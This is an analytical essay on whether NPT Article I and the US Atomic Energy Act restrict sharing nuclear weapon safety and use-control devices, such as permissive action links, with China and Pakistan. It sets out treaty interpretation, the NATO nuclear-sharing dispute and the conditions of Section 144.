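# Nonproliferation Treaty Article I as a legal barrier to sharing weapon safety technology

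## The safety devices and the states that wanted them

Nuclear weapons carry devices that prevent accidental detonation and unauthorized use. Engineers in the United States developed many of these devices, and since the 1960s American governments have had to decide which other nuclear-armed countries should have them. Two laws affect this decision. Article I of the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids the states that had nuclear weapons first to help others acquire them. The Atomic Energy Act, the main American statute on nuclear matters, keeps weapon information from almost everyone. Both laws are meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It is less clear whether they also restrict help with making existing weapons safer, and American officials have given different answers for different countries. A similar question could arise for artificial intelligence if a government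 wanted to share its methods for testing and restraining AI systems with a rival but found that export law covered them.

An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion would endanger people far beyond the country that owned the weapon. Fallout crosses borders, and a government that detects a nuclear explosion during a crisis may mistake it for the start of an attack. By this reasoning, every country benefits when all arsenals are safe, including those of its rivals. The United States has acted on this reasoning only in part. It passed protective technology, or at least the ideas behind it, to Britain, France, the Soviet Union and later Russia, but withheld key parts from China and Pakistan.

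Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed most American nuclear weapons, thought withholding safety technology made the world more dangerous. In the New York Times report *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, Sanger and Broad (2007) quoted him on the coded locks used on American weapons: "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this." His examples of possible members included India, Pakistan, China and Iran, which had no bomb.

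Around 1960 Agnew went with a team of inspectors to look at American weapons stationed with allies in Europe. At a German airfield they found a foreign pilot in the cockpit of an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The inspectors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to take off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb. American laboratories developed the coded lock soon afterwards in response to the inspectors' findings.

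Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, picked out a 1987 article by Dan Caldwell and a 1993 article by Gregory Giles as the best statements of the case for sharing the locks. But demand was patchy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*, a 2005 briefing for American legislators, proposals to share the locks reportedly met with little interest even between the United States and Britain.

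### Accidents and unauthorised use

Engineers distinguish *weapon safety*, which means measures against accidental detonation, for example in a fire or a fall, from *use control*, which means measures against unauthorised use. A component that reliably survives a plane crash may offer little resistance to a thief, who can plan how to defeat it and has tools and time. American officials nonetheless manage both together as "surety". The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2009), an order for the agency that builds the American warheads, requires controls against adverse environments and unauthorised acts in the same sentence.

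Much of the accident risk lies in the conventional explosive. In most weapons, a shell of high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or enriched uranium, and the whole shell must detonate almost simultaneously to compress the core enough for a nuclear explosion. Crawford (2023) points out that this difficulty is itself a protection, because a malfunction that fires a single detonator will destroy the weapon but is unlikely to set off the whole shell in the way a nuclear explosion requires. American designers aim to keep the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT below one in a million if the explosive goes off at one point. They also aim to keep the chance that a failed component causes a nuclear detonation below one in a billion in normal conditions and below one in a million in an accident.

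*Insensitive high explosive* is a conventional explosive that fire or impact is unlikely to set off. Designers use it in place of more easily triggered kinds to lower the risk one step earlier, by making a conventional explosion less likely. This matters even where a nuclear yield is next to impossible, since a conventional explosion inside a warhead can scatter plutonium over the surroundings.

An *environmental sensing device* is a safety component that lets a weapon arm only after sensing the conditions of a normal delivery. For a missile warhead, these are violent acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration as it reenters the atmosphere. A warhead in a burning truck has not gone through them, so the device keeps it from arming. The W-25, an American warhead for an air-to-air rocket of the 1950s, got such a device only in its second version, according to Crawford. The device mainly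 guards against accidents, but it also hinders anyone who steals a warhead without its missile.

Designers have reason to put several such mechanisms in one weapon. In 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two large bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The accident overcame all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of the bombs.

A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a use-control device, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. Sanger and Broad describe it as essentially a switch in the firing circuit. The user enters a number, and the correct number starts the timer for arming and detonation. Most of these switches disable themselves after a fixed number of wrong entries, and some damage the warhead so that it cannot be used.

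### From the fence to the warhead

These technologies differ in how closely they are tied to the weapon. The least closely tied is *physical protection*, which includes fences, sensors, guards, vaults and transport equipment that stay outside the weapon. The United States supplied a good deal of it to Russia in the 1990s under Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme Congress set up in 1991 to secure and dismantle the Soviet arsenal. The Congressional Research Service lists bars for windows, blast-proof doors, secure rail cars and bullet-proof blankets, followed later by cameras and more sophisticated sensors. American officials also sent ordinary blankets after finding that guards were leaving their posts to gather firewood. Radiation detectors also fall into this category, since they register nuclear material leaving a site without touching a warhead. The United States has done this general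 kind of work even with China. NTI, an American nonprofit concerned with nuclear risks, notes that the two governments opened a joint centre on nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, although strategic competition has since derailed their official cooperation.

Safety procedures govern the people who handle nuclear weapons, and *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott 2005) treats them as a separate category from technical devices. The best known is the two-person rule, under which nobody can fire a weapon alone. Others include vetting staff and storing the fissile core apart from the rest of the warhead. Most observers in 2005 believed India and Pakistan stored their cores this way. Procedures can also replace hardware. For decades, American submarines at sea carried missiles without PALs, and a launch required several keys and the participation of most of the crew. Foreign officers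 can learn such procedures in a classroom without anyone opening a warhead.

A permissive action link (PAL) protects the weapon itself, though early models did so only lightly. The first were mechanical combination locks with three digits, later increased to four so that two people could each hold half the code. Electromechanical switches followed. They were attached to the weapon's circuitry and took a four-digit code from a portable box or an aircraft cockpit. In 1981, mechanical locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

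Designers built later permissive action links (PALs) deep inside the warhead, so no one can add them to a finished bomb, and whoever designs one must know how the bomb is built. These PALs also had longer codes, first six digits and then twelve, and let one transmission unlock a whole group of weapons. Environmental sensing devices and insensitive high explosive are also integral to the weapon. The sensing device must match the way the weapon travels to its target, and the explosive is the charge that sets off the nuclear explosion.

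This order matters legally because nobody has published a firm test of what Article I prohibits. The Congressional Research Service found no public State Department opinion on what would breach it, and reported that legal advisers had looked instead to precedents in American domestic law. Under that approach, the closer the help comes to a weapons programme, the more likely it is to break the law. Food aid could in theory count as help, since it frees money that a government can spend on bombs, but the United States gives it anyway because the connection is so loose. Transferable funds would raise more suspicion than food.

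The rule of thumb makes sense for the safety devices. A fence suitable for a bank could also protect a warhead, so the supplier needs to know nothing about the warhead, and the fence does not change how it works. Helping with a permissive action link (PAL) is different because the Congressional Research Service judges that it would require access to the weapons. American engineers would then be working on another country's bomb and drawing on what they know about building American ones. An official asked to approve the work would have trouble separating protection from weapon design.

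Inner devices can also change what a commander can do. The American armed forces resisted PALs until they saw that locked weapons could be sent to scattered bases in a crisis and stay under central control. Washington wanted to keep India and Pakistan from deploying their weapons at all, so in their case this was an argument against sharing. The Congressional Research Service reports the same worry about insensitive explosive. *More Will Be Worse*, an essay on the dangers of new nuclear arsenals, favours sharing whatever improves safety and security without making forces readier for use, and warns that a broader effort could persuade new nuclear states that they can safely keep large arsenals on high alert. This is a more serious reply to Agnew than the objection he dismissed as nonsense, that the technology is classified, because it would hold even if no law existed.

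This order is only a rough guide. The general idea of a PAL has been public for decades, and a lecture on it requires no access to anybody's warhead, so the concept can be shared freely even when the device itself belongs at the inner end. The officials cited by Sanger and Broad made a similar distinction, saying that the United States had shared ideas about these safeguards but not the technologies. Outside help can also do harm. Guards can protect a few sites better than many, but a country that gathers its weapons in a few places is an easier target for a surprise attack, which is a current fear in Pakistan. Sanger and Broad report that after September 2001 a legal analysis in Washington concluded that supplying even protective gear would break the law if it aided Pakistan's weapons programme. The US government went on to pay for fences and surveillance systems there.

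### The treaty's two classes of state

Who receives the help matters as much as what kind of help it is. Article IX of the NPT defines a *nuclear-weapon state* as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other country is a *non-nuclear-weapon state*, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. Of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today, five are nuclear-weapon states under this definition and four are not.

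| Country | First nuclear test | Class under the NPT | Member of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state | Yes |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 1949 | Nuclear-weapon state | Yes |
| Britain | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state | Yes |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state | Yes, since 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state | Yes, since 1992 |
| India | 1974 | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Never joined |
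| Pakistan | 1998 | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Never joined |

American officials have defended this result as deliberate, though it can look absurd to give Pakistan the same label as Norway. A few months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Strobe Talbott, then Deputy Secretary of State, wrote that the United States could not concede, even by implication, that testing had made the two countries nuclear-weapon states. He argued that doing so would break faith with governments that could have built the bomb and chose not to, and might tempt others to seek the same status by testing.

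Classifying India and Pakistan as non-nuclear-weapon states restricts the country giving them help. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they never promised to refuse assistance with nuclear weapons. But the United States promised the treaty's other members that it would not assist any non-nuclear-weapon state in acquiring them, whether or not that state has signed. This ban posed no difficulty with Russia in the 1990s, because Russia counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's 1967 cutoff. China does too, so the ban cannot alone explain what Washington withheld from Beijing.

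## What Article I forbids, phrase by phrase

Article I is one sentence containing two promises. In UNODA's *Text of the Treaty*, published by the United Nations disarmament office, each nuclear-weapon state first undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons or "control over such weapons" to "any recipient whatsoever", "directly, or indirectly". The second promise is not to "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state, "in any way", to manufacture nuclear weapons, acquire them by other means or gain control over them. American officials divided the article in the same way in a once-confidential paper on the draft, which the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has made public. They added that both promises extend to other nuclear explosive devices, such as those meant for peaceful use.

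### Who each promise covers

The promise not to transfer weapons applies to every recipient. The United States may not hand a warhead to Britain, China, Pakistan or an armed group. The promise not to assist applies only to help for non-nuclear-weapon states, so it does not cover help for China, Russia, Britain or France. Under Article I, an American laboratory could help China design a safer bomb, or even a better one, so long as it did not hand over a bomb or control of one.

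This is unlikely to be a drafting slip, since the negotiators had used the wider phrase a few words earlier. The 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), forbids its parties to assist, encourage or induce "anyone", which shows that a small change in wording would have closed the gap. However, the United States has not joined that treaty, and a later agreement among other states cannot change what the NPT means.

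Some governments have disliked the gap. According to Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, Sri Lanka wanted the final document of the treaty's 1985 review conference to state that Article I ruled out transfers between nuclear-weapon states. The text already bans transfers of the weapons themselves. Ten years later Mexico objected that nuclear cooperation between the United States and Britain did not "comply with the spirit and objectives of the treaty", a weaker charge than a breach of its terms.

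### The rules for reading a treaty

Lawyers interpret disputed treaty words using the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also consider later agreements among the parties and later practice that shows the parties agree on a meaning. A word can have a special meaning if the parties intended one. Lawyers may use the negotiating records to confirm a meaning, or to find one when the other steps leave the text ambiguous or lead to an absurd result. The United States never joined the convention but accepts its rules as customary law (Colangelo 2025, *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law*).

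Hood adds that a negotiating record counts only if it shows an understanding that all the negotiating states shared, rather than one government's private interpretation of the words.

### Does a lock count as a weapon, or as control?

Neither a coded lock nor a block of conventional explosive is a nuclear weapon. In April 1967 the American government gave its allies written answers about the draft treaty, some of which Colangelo quotes. The Americans used "nuclear weapons" to mean bombs and warheads. They said the treaty did not prohibit the transfer of delivery systems, because it dealt "only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". According to the Congressional Research Service, officials also told Congress in 1968 that the treaty dealt only with what is prohibited.

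If the United States could give an ally a missile designed for a nuclear warhead without breaching Article I, it is hard to see how supplying a fence to put around a warhead would breach it. The comparison is limited, though, because the allies who received these answers had no warheads of their own to put on a missile. Pakistan does, so a missile given to Pakistan could complete a weapon.

"Control" is harder because dictionaries define it both as having power over something and as restraining it, and a permissive action link (PAL), a form of "use control", is designed as a restraint. Someone determined to read Article I broadly could argue that a PAL helps Pakistan acquire "control over such weapons", which the second promise explicitly forbids.

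Giving Pakistan a permissive action link (PAL) would not transfer control of nuclear weapons to it, because its government already commands its own bombs. A PAL moves power inside Pakistan, from the officers who hold the weapons to the leaders who hold the codes, whereas Article I concerns what a *state* acquires. The United States also cannot transfer control that it never had. The Congressional Research Service noted that a narrow interpretation of "control" would focus on another state's ability to use the weapon, and that the negotiators were mainly worried about allies making command decisions for American weapons in Europe. The British delegate at the talks defined proliferation as the moment when a state gained its own "independent capability to fire nuclear weapons", which Pakistan has with or without a PAL.

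Whether sharing a weapon's codes violates Article I depends on whose weapon it is. If Washington gave the Belgian air force the codes for an American bomb stored in Belgium, it would give Belgium the power to use the bomb, which Article I's first promise forbids. If American engineers helped Pakistan install a lock and Pakistani officers then chose their own codes, the United States would not be transferring that power. If Pakistan let Americans keep the codes, which is unlikely, the United States would gain control over a Pakistani weapon, and Article I does not forbid a nuclear-weapon state from receiving control.

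The Congressional Research Service nonetheless presumed that Article II would bar non-nuclear-weapon states that joined the treaty from receiving help with command and control, including PALs. Article II forbids these states to seek or receive "any assistance in the manufacture" of nuclear weapons. The researchers gave no argument for their presumption, which holds only if "manufacture" includes controlling a weapon after it has been made.

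### American bombs on allied bases

Governments have interpreted "transfer" and "control" much more loosely than they would need to in order to allow the sharing of weapon locks. The United States keeps an estimated 100 nuclear bombs at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, all non-nuclear-weapon states. American forces have custody of the bombs in peacetime. Allied crews train to handle and use them, and NATO policy allows the crews to do so in wartime.

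Washington argues that stationing a bomb on an ally's territory in peacetime transfers neither the bomb nor control over it. It said in its 1967 answers that if the allies decided to go to war, the treaty "would no longer be controlling". Colangelo objects that the host country's power to veto a launch from its territory looks like some degree of control, and that an allied pilot carrying the bomb to its target would seem to have much more.

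Colangelo still concludes that the arrangement is lawful. The Soviet Union knew about it during the negotiations, received the American interpretation and raised no public objection. According to an American telegram from January 1967, Soviet officials were not "enthusiastic" about some of the American interpretations but agreed that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. Colangelo argues that "transfer" and "control" therefore have a special meaning that excludes NATO's arrangements. By the same reasoning, he concludes that Russia's stationing of nuclear weapons in Belarus since 2023 is also lawful.

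Hood draws on much of the same history but reaches a different conclusion. In her account, the Americans deliberately drafted ambiguous wording because Moscow would not accept text that openly allowed everything NATO was doing. Nicholas Katzenbach, the American Under Secretary of State, wrote in 1968 that the Soviet Union "could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations". Many other governments had no chance to object, because 56 states had already signed when Washington published its interpretation, eight days after the treaty opened for signature. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing about the interpretation.

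Hood concludes that the treaty gives no clear answer on stationing bombs abroad, training allied crews or planning together. She finds it clear only that the treaty still applies in war. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, which suggests the treaty does not lapse automatically when fighting starts. In 1985 the parties also agreed that Articles I and II were central to preventing proliferation "under any circumstances".

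Hood has the better case on the special meaning. The Vienna rule depends on what the parties intended, and two governments were not all the parties, even if they wrote much of the text. Russia has not held to one interpretation either. It called NATO's practice a "blatant violation" in 2015. In 2023 President Putin cited the same practice to justify sending weapons to Belarus, which he said would not violate Russia's obligations.

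Whoever is right about NATO, the American position there makes it awkward for the United States to read Article I strictly when the subject is locks. The United States says a Dutch pilot has no control over the American bomb he trains to drop, so it can hardly argue that a Pakistani general gains control of a bomb he already commands when he receives a lock for it. A similar argument applies to training. India, which wanted a far stricter treaty, complained that the final text did not address training foreign troops to use nuclear weapons. If Article I does not cover that training, it should not cover a class on the two-person rule either.

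The NATO dispute is mostly about Article I's first promise, not to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them. Defenders of nuclear sharing can say that it discouraged the allies from building their own bombs, which bears on the second promise, not to help non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire them. That argument doesn't apply to helping Pakistan, because it has already built nuclear weapons.

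### Can a state manufacture a weapon it already has?

In ordinary speech, to manufacture a bomb is to make it, so nobody can manufacture one that already exists. The negotiating history may support a wider meaning. The Congressional Research Service reported that the negotiators meant "manufacture" to cover the whole process of acquiring a weapon, from beginning to end. Its source was a 1969 book by Mason Willrich, a lawyer at the American arms control agency from 1962 to 1965, who left before American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the article's wording in 1966 and 1967. His account is useful evidence, but by Hood's test it would also need to show that the other delegations shared this understanding.

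The wording was broad for a sensible reason. A nuclear weapon needs such precise design and construction that even a hint, such as how to shape the core, can help a new programme. If "manufacture" meant only final assembly, a supplier could help with every earlier step and claim to have kept its promise.

This explains why the word covers the early steps toward a bomb, but it leaves open whether the word also covers work on a finished one. The drafters had little reason to consider that question, since the typical non-nuclear-weapon state in 1968 had no bomb to improve. The text did not clearly provide for the arsenals that India and Pakistan built later.

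In some cases, the design of the safety device can settle whether helping with it counts as helping to manufacture a weapon. Fitting something like the early mechanical PALs to a completed Pakistani bomb would leave Pakistan with the same number of bombs and the same explosive power, so it would be hard to call that manufacture. But because modern PALs sit deep inside the warhead, Pakistan could use them only by making new warheads or rebuilding old ones. An American engineer who helped would be taking part in making a weapon, even if his own component only prevented its use.

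The same is true of insensitive high explosive. A country adopting it has to replace the charge around the core, which means remaking part of the weapon. The Congressional Research Service also mentions shaping the core so that it gives no nuclear yield if the explosive goes off wrongly. Explaining this safety measure to another country would mean explaining how to design the central part of a bomb.

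Article I forbids help to acquire "nuclear weapons" and contains no exception for a country that already has some. Some defenders of sharing might argue that Pakistan has already "acquired" nuclear weapons and cannot acquire them again, but that reading goes too far because it would also allow the United States to help Pakistan build more bombs.

### The argument from inducement

The best argument for the broad reading applies even if a lock is not part of a bomb. A government that fears accidents and theft has reason to keep its warheads in pieces and under guard. With reliable locks and explosives that survive a fire, it can keep complete weapons, spread them among military units and hold them ready. It may then need more warheads, since it would have more bases and missiles to supply. On this view, American help with safety would "induce" Pakistan to build more weapons, or at least to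 assemble the ones it had stored as parts. The argument came up when American officials considered helping Pakistan and India after the 1998 tests.

Each step is plausible, and American commanders came to support PALs because PALs gave them the freedom to disperse weapons. The legal case for the step about assembly is also stronger than it first appears. If "manufacture" extends to the end of the acquisition process, putting the core into the warhead could be its last stage. India and Pakistan reportedly stored cores and warheads separately.

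The argument is weaker where it moves from deployment to manufacture. Article I does not mention deploying weapons or putting them on alert, and its second promise covers only manufacture, acquisition and control. A country could deploy every warhead it owns without making another. The 2017 ban treaty is wider. It also prohibits possessing and stockpiling nuclear weapons, and its parties may not assist with any prohibited activity, so even helping another country build a better storage vault might be unlawful.

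To "induce" someone to do something ordinarily means to lead or persuade them to do it. If the United States offered locks on condition that Pakistan assembled its weapons, that would be inducement. If Pakistan took the locks and later decided to build more weapons because of a crisis with India, the locks might have made the decision easier without causing it. Treating every foreseeable side effect as inducement would make the term so broad that it covered even food aid.

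Governments have never agreed on exactly what Article I forbids. The nuclear weapons ban treaty negotiated in 2017, almost fifty years after the NPT opened for signature, used the same verbs, "assist", "encourage" and "induce". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, the Netherlands asked negotiators to define them, Singapore called the provision "not clear", and some countries worried that it might affect unrelated trade.

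"Encourage" may support the broad reading better than "induce" does. The article forbids encouraging "any" non-nuclear-weapon state, not only the one receiving help. If Pakistan builds the bomb and then gets American assistance with it, other governments may decide that the penalty for building one is temporary. The Congressional Research Service reported a fear that such help would look like "a wink and a nod", and cited a Chinese official who had said North Korea wanted to become the next India or Pakistan. This is a serious objection to a large, public programme, but a weaker one to a quiet seminar on locks. The objection, too, needs a limit, because lifting sanctions or signing a trade deal could send the same signal.

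### Which reading fits the treaty better

Supporters of either reading can appeal to the treaty's purpose in good faith, much as both sides do in the dispute over NATO's bombs. The preamble links the spread of nuclear weapons to a greater danger of nuclear war. A lock that prevents an unauthorised launch reduces that danger, which favours the narrow reading. But the parties chose to reduce it by stopping more countries from getting the bomb, and a rule that loosens once a country has one may weaken that approach.

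The treaty's preamble gives some support to the narrow reading. In it, the parties say that technological by-products of work on nuclear explosives should be available to all of them for peaceful purposes. Shaker (2016), in a history of the treaty first published in 1980, describes how several non-nuclear-weapon states pressed for these "spin-off" benefits. The parties therefore did not treat a technology as forbidden merely because it came out of weapons work. The preamble easily covers a radiation detector for a port, but not a warhead lock, since guarding a weapon for later use is not a peaceful purpose. Pakistan, as a non-party, has no claim to the benefits anyway. The preamble therefore does not support sharing the lock, though it does not make sharing it unlawful.

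Later statements by governments differ. Morocco said in 1980 that it was difficult not to regard the transfer of nuclear technology and equipment as contrary to Article I. In 2005 Libya wanted nuclear-weapon states to share know-how only for peaceful purposes, which would exclude PALs. The American Congress took a more permissive view in 2002, making it national policy to work with India and Pakistan, consistently with the NPT, on protecting "nuclear devices" from theft, unauthorised use and "accidental employment". Congress must have thought that at least some help of this kind was lawful. None of these statements shows agreement among the parties, which the Vienna rules require.

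Open accusations might have clarified the article over time, but the governments best placed to make them have rarely done so. Kate Deere examined Article I in a chapter of a nuclear law volume edited by Black-Branch and Fleck. According to the editors' summary, she found evidence of actions that could amount to breaches, but also an apparent general commitment among the five nuclear-weapon states not to accuse one another openly. Each of them is therefore largely free to act on its own reading of the article.

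The narrow reading is better for a lock fitted to an existing weapon and for general advice about locks, because it keeps "manufacture" close to its ordinary meaning and does not require predicting what the recipient will do next. The broad reading is more convincing for anything that has to go inside a new or rebuilt warhead, though it hardly needs the inducement argument there, since helping with such a component would be helping to make a weapon.

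### Five transfers to two countries

The table applies both readings to five kinds of American help. The narrow reading forbids help with making a weapon or gaining the power to fire one. The broad reading also forbids help that could lead a non-nuclear-weapon state to build, assemble or deploy more weapons. The table covers only Article I, so American domestic law could still forbid a transfer marked as allowed.

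| Item sent | China, narrow reading | China, broad reading | Pakistan, narrow reading | Pakistan, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Doubtful around a weapon store, allowed elsewhere |
| Radiation detector | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Doubtful at a weapons plant, allowed at a port |
| PAL concept | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if general | Doubtful if general, forbidden if tailored to Pakistan's weapons |
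| PAL hardware | Allowed | Allowed, unless a lock itself counts as "control" | Allowed on a finished weapon, forbidden inside a new one | Forbidden |
| Safer explosive | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, because it is part of making the warhead | Forbidden |

On a broad reading, Article I could forbid even helping Pakistan build a fence around a weapon store. The fence adds nothing to a bomb and may give the army a reason to leave its weapons there, but a strict lawyer could say that it supports the weapons programme by making the arsenal easier to keep. A detector at a port is less difficult to justify, because it would catch stolen material whoever had made it. The main disagreement is over permissive action links (PALs). A general talk about why codes should be long, or why a lock should disable itself after several wrong entries, would mostly cover what Pakistani engineers could find in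 public sources. But if the engineers describe their own firing circuit and ask where the switch should go, answering them would be helping with a particular weapon.

Article I does not forbid sharing with China in any row of the table, with the possible exception of PAL hardware. That exception depends on treating a lock as "control" and then assuming that the United States can transfer control over a weapon it has never held. An American official who wanted a legal reason to refuse China would have had to look outside Article I.

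## What the Atomic Energy Act and related US rules forbid

The Atomic Energy Act restricts sharing information about nuclear weapons with any country, so even Britain, the closest nuclear partner of the United States, needs special permission to receive weapon designs. The Act therefore gives American officials grounds for refusing China that Article I does not. Other US rules mainly affect countries that never joined the NPT, and add to the obstacles for India and Pakistan.

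### Secret from creation

The Act's category for nuclear secrets is *Restricted Data*. The current definition published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers "all data concerning" the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on making plutonium and enriched uranium or producing energy from them. Data leave the category only when officials declassify them or formally move them out of it.

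Under U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954), information that meets the definition of Restricted Data is secret without any official deciding to classify it. If an engineer at an American laboratory sketches a new way of locking a warhead, the sketch is secret before anyone else has seen it. The definition has no exception for ideas that would make a weapon safer. Most other government secrets, including what the Act calls "defense information", become secret when an official judges that they bear on national defence and marks them secret.

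The definition of Restricted Data also covers information about other countries' weapons. *The Public Health and Welfare*, the volume of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, includes a procedure for removing information about "the atomic energy programs of other nations" from that category. The procedure would have no purpose if such information could not be Restricted Data. So if Pakistani engineers described their firing circuit to American colleagues, the Americans' notes could become secret under American law.

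According to the Congressional Research Service, most weapons-related data, including some on safety, security, fuzing and firing, is either Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, a related category. Since only some safety and security data is covered, it may not include the general idea of a permissive action link (PAL), which is already public. Equipment that stays outside the warhead is also easier to discuss, because the Act's definition of an atomic weapon excludes any separable means of transporting it. A secure rail car, for example, is not part of a weapon.

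The Act originally put the Atomic Energy Commission in charge of these secrets. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and the Department of Energy now handles its weapons work. Officials must continuously review Restricted Data and release whatever they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Energy and Defense departments jointly decide whether to release data that mainly concern the military use of weapons, and the President settles any disagreement.

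Declassification is of limited use for helping one country because it makes the information available to everyone. Before declassifying a lock design to help China, officials have to consider what would happen if North Korea or a terrorist group read it too.

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. The Departments of Energy and Defense can move data on the military use of weapons into this category if they can protect it adequately as ordinary defence information. The data is then easier to handle within the US government, but foreign governments still need a formal agreement to receive it. Since 2013, the departments have also been able to move weapon design information back into Restricted Data.

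The Act separately criminalizes communicating, receiving, tampering with and disclosing Restricted Data. The maximum penalty, life imprisonment, applies to someone who passes on the data intending to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation. Even a scientist who sent Pakistan a lock design out of fear of an accident might face this penalty, because a safer arsenal is an advantage to the country that owns it.

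### The laws of 1946, 1954 and 1958

Accounts of the Act sometimes conflate three laws that Congress passed over twelve years. Congress passed the first, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), a year after the first atomic bombs. It found the bomb's military significance "evident" but thought nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy. According to a history of nuclear secrecy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, this law created the category of Restricted Data and continued the wartime bomb project's strict controls on information.

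In August 1954 Congress renamed the law and rewrote most of it. The new version let the United States give allies some secret information for defence planning and training, but barred anything that would reveal important information about the design or fabrication of a weapon's nuclear components. In July 1958 Congress removed that bar and allowed the exchange of weapon information with countries that had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons.

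The Congressional Research Service dated the "substantial progress" test to 1954, but the notes in the U.S. Code place it in 1958. The date helps explain the test's purpose, because the 1954 law kept the core of weapon design from every foreign country and the test was part of a later exception to that rule. The Congressional Research Service reported that Britain was the only country able to meet the test when Congress added it.

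### The conditions for sharing a weapon design

Section 144(c) of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1958, would apply if the United States wanted to give another country the classified design of a modern PAL. It requires that the other country has made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", a phrase that the Act's list of definitions does not include. China, with its large arsenal, would seem to meet this requirement on any ordinary reading. The Congressional Research Service argued in 2005 that India and Pakistan did not meet it "according to the intent" of the Act, although both had tested weapons by then. That argument is reasonable, since Congress wrote the exception with Britain in mind, but the words alone would not clearly exclude either country.

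Section 144(c) also requires that the information be "necessary to improve" the other country's ability to design, develop or fabricate nuclear weapons. An official who found that information for Pakistan met this test would come close to admitting a breach of Article I's ban on helping with manufacture. The government would have to tell Congress that the lock improved Pakistan's ability to make weapons while assuring other governments that it did not help Pakistan make them.

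Sharing with China raises no such conflict with Article I, but the next condition is an obstacle. The other country must be making "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security" under an international arrangement. The Act defines this as a treaty in force or an international agreement approved by Congress, other than the agreement governing the nuclear cooperation. China would therefore have to be something like an ally, and the President could not meet the condition just by signing a lock-sharing agreement with Beijing.

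Pakistan is a more complicated case because it has cooperated with the American military. The United States designated it a major non-NATO ally in 2004. But that designation was a unilateral decision, not a treaty or an agreement approved by Congress, so by itself it would not meet the definition either.

The President must next determine that the cooperation "will promote and will not constitute an unreasonable risk to" American defence and security. Sharing a lock must therefore benefit American defence and security, not just do no harm. The U.S. Code also requires the determination in writing and an agreement that sets out the terms, duration and scope of the cooperation. The other country must promise in the agreement not to pass Restricted Data to unauthorised persons or beyond its jurisdiction without American consent.

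The agreement then goes to Congress for sixty days of continuous session. The foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses receive it, and the foreign affairs committees must hold hearings and recommend approval or disapproval. The agreement takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. Since the President can veto such a resolution, opponents would normally need a two-thirds majority in each house. The harder conditions apply before the agreement reaches Congress.

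U.S. Code's *Military Application of Atomic Energy* has a separate provision for hardware. It allows the President to authorise the sale, lease or loan of "nonnuclear parts of atomic weapons", which include PALs and insensitive high explosive, to a country that has made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. It also covers nonnuclear parts of the wider weapon system, if the transfer does not contribute significantly to the recipient's ability to design or make weapons. The mutual-defence condition also applies to these transfers.

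| What the United States may share | Section | Must the country have made substantial progress? | Must it be a mutual-defence partner? | Time before Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data on civilian nuclear energy and on health and safety, but not weapon design | 144(a) | No | No | 30 days, or 60 for larger reactors |
| Data for defence plans, training, assessing enemies and fitting weapons to delivery systems | 144(b) | No | Yes | 60 days |
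| Data on nuclear weapons, including their design | 144(c) | Yes | Yes | 60 days |
| Data for accounting for weapons and materials, or for verifying a treaty | 144(d) | No | No | 60 days |
| Nonnuclear parts of nuclear weapons | 91(c) | Yes | Yes | 60 days |

Section 144(a) covers "health and safety" without requiring weapons progress or an alliance, but it offers little way around those stricter conditions because Congress excluded Restricted Data on the design or fabrication of atomic weapons. The section might still cover the medical effects of plutonium scattered by an accident, but it would not cover a component that prevents the accident.

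### The 1994 amendment

Section 144(d), which Congress added in October 1994, is the most useful provision for a country that is not an ally. It lets the Department of Energy, with the Defense Department's help, give another country the Restricted Data needed for controlling and accounting for nuclear materials, for "the control of and accounting for atomic weapons", for verifying a treaty, or for setting international standards for classifying nuclear information. The amendment does not require the country to be an ally or to have made progress on weapons, so China and Pakistan are as eligible as Britain.

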